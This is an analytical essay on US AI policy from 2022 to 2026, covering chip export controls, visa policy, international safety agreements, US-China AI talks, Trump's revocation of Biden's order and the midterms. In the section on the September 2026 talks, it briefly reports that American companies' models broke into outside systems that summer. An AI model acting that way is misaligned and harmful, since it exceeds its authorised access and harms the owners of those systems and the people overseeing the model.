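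The controls probably matter more for using AI than for developing it. A company can train a good model with a few thousand chips, but serving hundreds of millions of people, or running thousands of agents at once, takes far more. A shortage of chips for serving models may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, since foreign customers can then run the models on their own chips. If so, the controls preserved part of the American lead in computing but helped Chinese technology spread, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Reich's hope that American leadership would put American values into the world's AI.

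### China's objections and the American reply

The Chinese government objected to the controls from the start. In October 2022 its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and keep its technological dominance. In December China disputed the controls at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the United States had defined national security too broadly and was disrupting global supply chains. The day after the October 2023 revision, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China opposed forming exclusive groups to stop other countries from developing AI.

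American officials replied that the controls were narrow. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in everything else. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the October 2023 revision was meant to deny chips to the Chinese military, not to hurt China's economy. The United States also told the World Trade Organization that the organization had no authority to review a member's judgment about its own security.

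China had a good case that the controls were too broad. A processor that can simulate a nuclear explosion can also train a chatbot, so a rule based on performance inevitably hits civilian companies. The 2023 revision widened the controls after little more than a year. Sullivan had also said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, which is an economic aim as well as a military one.

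But China's objection does not address the American point about verification. Chinese policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, and the bureau cannot send inspectors into every data center to check how chips are used. If the military use is dangerous enough, a rule based on performance may be the only one officials can enforce. China also weakened its complaint about supply chains when it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023 and of rare earths in 2025.

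### How the chip rules changed after 2024

In January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden proposed to extend chip export licensing to the whole world. Under his AI Diffusion Rule, close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries would face limits on how many they could buy, and China would remain shut out. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. Poland, a NATO member placed in the middle group, protested, as did other partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

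Trump then loosened the restrictions on China itself. He blocked the H20 in April 2025, let Nvidia sell it again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December agreed to allow sales of the H200 for a 25% share. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, more than three times the threshold at which Biden barred chips. Taking a share of the sales also makes it harder for the US government to argue that only security matters.

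*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that few of the chips were moving to China by September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in November that orders were scarce. He thought Chinese companies were trying to build their own supply of chips and were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, Chinese companies were turning down much better processors to become independent of American ones. That would be a drawback of using chips as a weapon, since it gives the other side a reason to make its own.

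Trump tightened the rules again in November 2026, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Export controls traditionally cover shipments of physical goods, but a Chinese company that rents an Nvidia server in Malaysia over the internet imports nothing. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, called this kind of remote access "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Lawler's bill to cover remote access had passed the House but not the Senate. Biden had proposed a rule in 2024 that would have made cloud companies report large foreign training runs, but never completed it.

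The new rule requires licenses for the chips rather than for renting out their computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will use the chips to give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing. The data center's operator also needs one if it takes on such customers later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, those chips would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company could not train one of the largest models in a data center that stayed under the limit.

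A company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers, though the bureau counts linked ones together. The company could also use unlimited computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The bureau reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to security. Checking that a customer uses the chips only for recommendations will be difficult, because the same hardware can train a language model.

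The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Singapore-based Megaspeed International, which supplies Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

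Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. The document also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Trump thus rejected Biden's plan for worldwide licensing and then adopted a smaller version of it for the countries that worried him most.

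### Visas and recruitment under section 5.1

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied who wrote the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree only roughly indicates where someone was born, but the National Foundation for American Policy found a similar pattern in business, where immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. Li herself came from China as a teenager.

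The share of the world's top AI researchers working in the United States also fell, from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%, according to MacroPolo. Much of this shift came from China training and keeping more researchers, so American visa policy could influence only part of it.

In Order 14110, Biden said he wanted foreign AI talent "not just to study, but to stay". Section 5.1 gave federal departments many tasks, with deadlines of 45 to 180 days. The State Department had to speed up visa appointments, set up a program to find and recruit researchers overseas, and consider letting workers renew their visas without leaving the country. The Department of Homeland Security had to clarify the immigration routes for people of "extraordinary ability" and start-up founders, and continue modernizing the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The Labor Department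 had to ask the public which AI and technical jobs had too few American workers.

The departments completed some of this work. In early 2024 the State Department ran a trial that let up to 20,000 H-1B workers renew their visas inside the United States, but it did not make the trial permanent before Biden left office. The Labor Department asked for public input in December 2023 but did not change its list of shortage occupations. Employers sponsoring a green card for a listed occupation can skip a slow test of the labor market. Homeland Security published its H-1B rule in December 2024.

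The State Department's most useful change was probably removing China, India and more than 30 other countries from its skills list in December 2024. Before then, many visitors on J-1 exchange visas, including researchers, had to return home for two years before they could get an H-1B visa or a green card if their field was on the list for their country. After the change, a Chinese machine learning researcher whose only obstacle was this list could stay.

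Biden could not change the main limits on skilled immigration because Congress set them by law. Companies can obtain only 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of employment-based green cards, so an Indian engineer may wait decades for one. Several of Biden's instructions also told departments only to "consider" acting, so they could comply without changing anything.

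Biden's security policies also worked against recruitment. He kept a 2020 Trump proclamation that bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in America as an export to that person's country, so a chip company may need a license before a Chinese engineer can work on certain projects. These rules address a real risk, because people can carry knowledge home. But they also gave Chinese students reason to doubt that they were welcome, even though Biden had ordered a new visa guide for AI.gov.

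Trump's revocation of Order 14110 ended the unfinished tasks in section 5.1. It did not cancel the H-1B rule or the new skills list, because the departments had issued those under immigration law. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, initially for one year. His officials later said it did not apply to people changing status inside the country. Stanford could therefore hire its own Indian PhD graduate without the payment if the graduate was still in the United States, but would owe $100,000, more than many young researchers earn in a year, if the graduate was living in Toronto.

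Homeland Security also replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that favors higher-paid jobs. This could help experienced, highly paid AI engineers at the expense of recent graduates joining start-ups. Trump's policy toward Chinese students was less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively" revoke their visas, including those of students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

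### Harris in London and the Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the October order, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. Britain was hosting the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and its government wanted to focus on the most advanced models. Harris argued for a wider definition of safety. She accepted that AI might help create cyberattacks or biological weapons that endangered humanity. But she suggested that the threat was also existential for an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, or a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

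Vice President Harris's argument brought the concern with rights in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into a debate about catastrophic risks. Critics in Britain thought she was upstaging the AI Safety Summit, particularly because she announced the American AI Safety Institute the same day. A country that wants to lead on safeguards has to compete with its allies for that role while also cooperating with them.

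At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and develop their own policies. China signed two weeks after Washington tightened the chip controls. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore also signed, and Trump's 2026 rule singled out all three as diversion risks.

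China was not part of the second day's more practical agreement. The European Union and ten countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Excluding China made it easier to discuss national security, but it left out the country most likely to produce a rival to the models they wanted to test. The summit's most lasting product was probably a regular scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio with experts nominated by participating governments, including China's.

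### The G7 code and the declaration on military AI

The Group of Seven (G7), made up of the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy, started talks on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The White House said in July that it wanted the American companies' voluntary commitments to support this Hiroshima process. On October 30, the day Biden signed his order, the G7 published 11 principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code closely resembles the companies' promises to Biden, including those to test models and label AI-made content.

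The G7's code of conduct was also voluntary, but the G7 later added a common reporting system, which Biden had failed to ask for at home. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich democracies, opened it in 2025, and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published answers to the same questions about their practices. The companies still reported on themselves, without an outside audit.

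Military AI needed a separate agreement because the others dealt mainly with civilian use. The State Department proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Harris announced in London that about 30 other countries had joined. By late 2024, 58 countries had joined, including Japan, Germany and Britain but not China or Russia.

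Governments that endorsed the declaration said they would review whether military AI complied with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate it, and test it throughout its life. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They did not promise to involve a human in every decision to fire, and did not ban any weapon. An early draft said states should keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed this from the final version.

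| Agreement | Who joined | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Test, secure and report on advanced models |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, including China | Identify shared risks and develop national policies |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Ten countries, the European Union and leading companies | Let governments help test models before release |
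| Military declaration, 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024, without China or Russia | Review, oversee and test military AI |

None of the four is legally binding. They still helped countries that already meant to act, because a small government can copy a testing standard more easily than it can write one. They had much less influence on governments that did not want to comply.

### Talks with China in September and November 2026

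Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their representatives met once, in Geneva, in May 2024. In November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that the State Department had dropped from its declaration.

Stan wrote that Trump also discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but that they signed nothing. Their officials held AI talks during trade consultations that September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also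 agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the United States and China would both call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list called it AI. A more serious uncertainty, which Berkowitz also noted, was what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. American companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer, and neither government has explained whether Washington would have to report a similar case or only one that affected China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

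In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Biden could have said the same, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

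The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said their countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions. Xi's support for cooperation suited China's interests, since shared rules would restrain the leading country more than the one behind, but that does not make the risks he named less real.

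The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quoted him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a battle already under way would break the first version, but not necessarily the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

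The rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved there, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, because neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, and both give up little by keeping a human in charge of that decision. China likewise signed the Bletchley Declaration despite the new export controls of October 2023.

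Exchanging test methods and reporting incidents will be harder to separate from competition. A good test for whether a model can write a cyberweapon contains clues about how to write one. A government that reports a dangerous failure also shows a rival something about what its companies' models can do, and the rival may use that information to catch up or to justify tighter controls. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

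## The 2025 revocation and a different definition of leadership

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Order 14110 on his first day back in office. He did, and three days later he signed a second order telling agencies to find and undo the actions they had taken under Biden's order. The second order described American leadership as "global AI dominance" and set no aims for safety, civil rights or workers. Over the next two years, his administration brought back several of Biden's aims, mostly on security, under other names.

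### The orders of January 20 and 23, 2025

In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI. His stated reasons concerned diversity programs, immigration and climate rules, not AI.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions immediately, so agencies no longer had to complete the tasks they hadn't finished. It did not cancel what agencies had already issued under their own legal powers. A regulation, for example, stays in force until the agency that made it changes it or a court strikes it down.

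The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on January 23, therefore directed Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that conflicted, or might conflict, with the policy of dominance. It did not require anyone to consider whether an action had prevented harm. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.

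The words "as far as the law allowed" mattered because an agency usually can't repeal a regulation without publishing a proposal, reading the public's comments and giving reasons that will stand up in court. OMB can rewrite a memorandum without any of those steps. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on federal AI, and OMB took 70.

### The case against Biden's order

Republicans had argued for revocation for over a year. Their party platform of July 2024 called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Other critics added that Biden had bypassed Congress.

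NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, made the argument about innovation within hours of Biden signing the order. It called the order a "red tape wishlist" and predicted that the rules would keep new companies out of the market. The order's defenders could point out that it assigned most of its tasks to federal agencies. The reporting duty applied mainly to developers of the largest models, which no small newcomer could afford to train. It had produced only one survey by the time Trump revoked the order.

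The critics' stronger argument was that the dozens of voluntary guidelines Biden had asked for could later have legal consequences. An agency might make them compulsory, or a judge might use them to decide whether a company had been careless. A start-up's lawyers would have had to consider this in 2024, even though nothing yet bound the company. Critics predicted this burden, but the order did not last long enough for anyone to measure it.

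The objection about Congress was stronger. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", where members objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Biden's defenders answered that he had repeatedly asked Congress to legislate, and that presidents have always directed their own agencies. That answer covers most of the order but not the reporting rule, which was the part critics objected to. But Congress passed no general AI law, so the practical alternative to Biden's reporting rule was no federal rule.

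Critics of the equity provisions feared that the government would push companies to build political views into their products. They found an example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini generated images of German Second World War soldiers as Black and Asian, and the company suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. But Google had made that mistake on its own. Biden's civil rights provisions mostly concerned decisions about tenants, job applicants, defendants and people who need benefits, where existing law already forbade discrimination. In its 2024 memorandum, OMB did go somewhat further, as the critics said, by asking agencies to reduce "harmful bias" as well as unlawful discrimination.

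Trump's own policy is open to the same complaint. In July 2025 he signed an order to stop the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Biden never made a company's federal contracts depend on the political views in its chatbot's answers.

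### Leadership as dominance

Biden had written that leadership includes "pioneering those systems and safeguards" that a country needs to use AI responsibly. By that definition, America could have the best models and still fail to lead. Trump wrote in Order 14179 that the country's policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Leadership in this sense means being ahead of other countries. Trump attributed America's lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and promised to remove policies that "act as barriers" to innovation.

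Trump did set one condition, writing that to keep its lead the country must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Like the argument for responsible leadership, this makes a value a requirement for leading. Trump gave no more evidence for his requirement than Biden had given for his.

Biden's order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and Trump's only two, so Trump's was bound to leave things out, but the omissions are still striking. The word "safe" occurs only in the title of Biden's order. Trump did not mention privacy, civil rights or workers, although his own 2019 order had listed the protection of civil liberties and privacy among its principles.

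The revocation probably had little practical effect on workers. Biden had asked for studies of AI's effect on jobs and for advice to employers, including a reminder that they must pay people for all hours worked under automated monitoring. A warehouse that times its packers with software still had to obey wage law, but the Labor Department no longer had the president's instruction to explain how that law applies to the software.

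Civil rights law also remained in force, though federal officials now had less reason to apply it to algorithms. In June 2026, the White House wrote about a memorandum on AI in national security, "Civil liberties and Constitutional protections are non-negotiable" (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). This was a narrower idea of rights, because civil liberties protect people from the state and do not help a tenant whom a private landlord's screening software turns down because of her race.

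### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan. They published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025). Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centers, and diplomacy and security. Most of the actions are recommendations, which agencies had to turn into rules, grants or contracts.

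The tone is that of a race, but a reader who knew Biden's order would recognize many of the proposals.

| Aim | Under Biden | In the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing powerful models | AI Safety Institute | The same body, as CAISI, to test for national security risks |
| Public computing | NAIRR pilot | A permanent operating center for the NAIRR |
| Dangerous biology | Federally funded labs to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers who screen orders | The same duty, with better enforcement |
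| Deepfakes | Labels for AI-made content | Standards for spotting fake evidence in court |
| Jobs | Studies of AI's effects, advice to employers | Studies of AI's effects, retraining |
| Chips for China | Export controls | Stricter enforcement, including checks on where chips are |
| Discrimination | One of the order's main subjects | Dropped, with NIST told to remove diversity from its risk framework |

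Trump's advisers also wrote that developers do not understand the most advanced systems well, and recommended federal research on how to interpret and control them. Biden's staff would have agreed with this, but the two administrations disagreed most about discrimination and climate change, which the advisers also wanted removed from the NIST framework.

Infrastructure policy also combined continuity with change. In his last week in office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for AI data centers and expected their owners to supply clean power. Trump left it in force for six months, then replaced it on July 23, 2025. His order also offered federal land, along with loans, grants and quicker environmental reviews, for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. Trump dropped the expectation of clean power and included gas, coal and nuclear equipment among the things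 to build.

A second order issued the same day set up a program to export American AI as complete packages of chips, models and applications. In the order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, Trump wrote that the United States must also ensure that the world adopts its "technologies, standards, and governance models". Li and Reich had similarly argued in 2023 that America should lead so that its values would shape the technology. Trump's version is more commercial. On the current White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration predicts that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards. That may well be true of technical standards, since customers tend to adopt the conventions of the products they buy, but it is less clear that they also adopt the seller's views on privacy or free speech.

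### Federal moves against state AI laws

With no federal AI law expected soon, states had written their own, and Trump's allies tried to block those laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Action Plan then suggested that agencies steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules.

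In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He began it by tying American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". He told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most onerous. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a statute overriding state AI laws, except in areas such as child safety. His main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force models to give false answers.

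An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and a court must find that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The most likely constitutional argument is that a state law burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the farms are in other states. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

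A company that sells the same model everywhere has a fair complaint about fifty different sets of state rules, but for the largest models the patchwork was small. The two main laws, in California and New York, used the same threshold of training compute. Critics who had accused Biden of going around Congress said less about this order, even though it used lawsuits and grant money to pursue a policy that the Senate had just rejected almost unanimously.

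Despite the pressure, California's leaders proposed in November 2026 to require emergency shutdowns for dangerous models and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Security returns, and AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

By 2026 the Trump administration was adding its own federal oversight. In June, Order 14409 set up voluntary government testing of new models. The order was a compromise. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access before release, but the version Trump signed asked for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In its fact sheet on the order, the White House still called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

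In September the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. This weakened the argument that Washington wanted to impose safety rules on an unwilling industry. Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. His new task force then commissioned a report on AI's risks in hacking and biology and the risk of losing control over models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Biden had named nearly the same dangers in 2023 when he defined the models that worried him.

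On September 29, the day of the accord, Trump also signed Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that laws, regulations and contracts already in force keep the old words. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

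Until Congress defines the new term "superintelligence", it has the meaning that Congress gave "artificial intelligence" in 2020, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That includes spam filters and a veterans' hospital's risk calculator. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Many of them fear such a system, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban it.

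Agencies have mostly complied, with some confusion. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 research projects listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that the next Congress would not use "SI" except for a model at or near superintelligence.

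The order changes no company's duties, but the request for a legal definition is more serious. Many statutes rely on the 2020 definition. If Congress replaced it with one that covers only the most powerful systems, some duties could stop applying to the simple software that helps decide who gets a loan or a benefit.

### What the November 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. He thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

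Observers disagree about how much AI helped them win. Hashim thought it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, while the summary of The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The local results are easier to interpret because people voted directly on data centers, passing more than 30 measures to restrict them. Goldman Sachs warned investors that moratoria might affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

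On Hashim's early numbers, Democrats would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override him. A bill he opposes would therefore have its best chance as part of a larger bill that members of both parties want to pass, which is how the 2020 AI law passed.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new majority to divide because its winning candidates were very different kinds of Democrats with little consensus on what to do. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI. Representative Lori Trahan prefers the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. In November she released a new version with a "federal floor" on AI rules, a national minimum that states can exceed.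 Trump's advisers had wanted a ceiling. The new version also covers the risk of AI systems that build better AI.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to pass a bill of their choosing. The parties are closer on some points than that fear suggests. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Li had attacked the same idea in California's bill two years earlier.

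### Why some of Biden's measures outlasted his order

Measures were more likely to survive the revocation if someone outside the White House had completed, required or copied them. Unfinished work, such as the rule on developers' quarterly reports, was the first to go. The H-1B visa rule, which Homeland Security had finished, stayed. So did the AI inventories, which Congress requires, and the compute threshold, which two states had copied.

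Legal status only partly explains which of Biden's policies survived. Trump could have revoked Biden's order on investment in China as easily as Order 14110, but he kept it until Congress wrote it into statute. The AI Safety Institute also survived, under new names, without a statute behind it. Biden's worldwide chip rule was a published regulation, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it for a year and a half and then repealed it.

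OMB's 2024 memorandum is the best test of whether legal form decided which measures survived, because all its requirements had the same legal force and Trump's staff could have dropped any of them. They kept the tests, the independent reviews and the duty to stop using a system that fails, but removed the language on equity and the requirement to notify people whom an algorithm had harmed. So where Trump had a free choice, a measure's survival depended on his opinion of it, and its legal form mattered mainly when he wanted it gone. Finishing more rules would have protected some of Biden's program, but probably not the civil rights provisions, which Trump's side disliked most.

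Trump's own AI orders are no better protected. On the first day in office, the next president could revoke the December 2025 order on state laws, the testing program and the naming order all at once. Trump seems aware of this in at least one case, since Basu reported that he has asked Congress to write "Super Intelligence" into law.

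## Does acting responsibly help a country lead in AI?

Biden's staff never set out the case for responsible leadership as a formal argument, but their documents contain one:

1. The country that leads in AI shapes the rules and values that the rest of the world adopts.
2. America would shape better ones than its rivals.
3. Safeguards make people trust AI, and people who trust it adopt it faster, which strengthens the lead.
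4. America should therefore pursue both the lead and the safeguards.

The argument depends on its claim about trust. Without it, the belief that the leading country shapes the rules, and that America's rules would be better, is a reason to want America ahead but not a reason to accept a safeguard that slows it down. The argument is also incomplete, because safeguards may slow development even if they speed adoption. The conclusion follows only if the gain from faster adoption outweighs the delay.

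### The argument in Order 14110

In section 1 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, Biden wrote that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". He came closest to arguing that American rules would be better when he wrote that AI "reflects the principles of the people who build it" and expressed his faith in American ideals. Section 11 applied the idea that countries leading in AI shape its rules. It required the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those of the American companies, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to plan how to promote AI standards abroad, guided by the NIST framework.

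Section 2(b) claims that responsible innovation, competition and collaboration "will allow the United States to lead in AI". But the rest of the paragraph covers training, research, intellectual property, foreign talent and protecting small companies from dominant ones, and doesn't mention safety tests or civil rights rules. The policies it lists may well help a country lead, but they would do so even if they weren't called responsible.

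In section 2(h), Biden wrote that leadership is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that it "also means" pioneering safeguards and promoting them to the rest of the world. By this definition, a country with better safeguards leads more, and no evidence could show otherwise. Trump's 2025 definition left safeguards out, and neither president could prove the other's definition wrong. Evidence can help answer a separate question, whether safeguards help American companies win customers or build better models.

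Biden was more cautious about trust. In section 2(d) he wrote that Americans could trust AI to advance civil rights only if regulation was rigorous and developers were accountable, but he did not claim that this trust would lead them to use it more. In section 2(a) he hoped that testing would address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits", acknowledging that safeguards can reduce those benefits.

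### Does the leading country write the rules?

The European Union is the main counterexample. Its companies trail America's and China's in AI, yet its data protection law, in force since 2018, restricts some automated decisions and applies to some organizations outside Europe. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the EU was positioning itself as a frontrunner in AI governance. The EU's influence comes mainly from its market, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules wherever it trained its model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

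International AI principles have also spread without a single country leading the effort. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI principles in 2019, and Trump's first administration endorsed them. Daly and colleagues report that within weeks the G20 agreed on principles derived from them. The G20 includes China and Russia, which are not OECD members. Both sets of principles were non-binding, which made them easier to accept.

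American rules have spread in a similar way, through the G7's code of conduct and the state laws that copied Biden's compute threshold. This supports the case for responsible leadership, since a country with the best models but no rules gives others nothing to copy. But it also means a country can shape rules elsewhere without having the best models.

A technological lead still helps with some kinds of rules, because officials who can examine the newest models first are better placed to write tests for them. But that advantage may not last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also cites legal scholars who expect AI regulation to remain largely fragmented, in which case no country would write the world's rules.

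### Do other countries want American rules?

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) offers the best evidence on what people outside the United States think. The survey covered 25 countries, and Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January 8 and April 26, 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figures below are medians, so half the countries had a higher percentage and half a lower one.

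| Who would regulate AI | Trust them to do it effectively | Do not trust them |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People generally trusted America more than China to regulate AI, which supports Biden's argument, but they trusted the EU more than either. Trust in the United States varied widely by country. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted it, while people in most European countries broadly distrusted it. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not.

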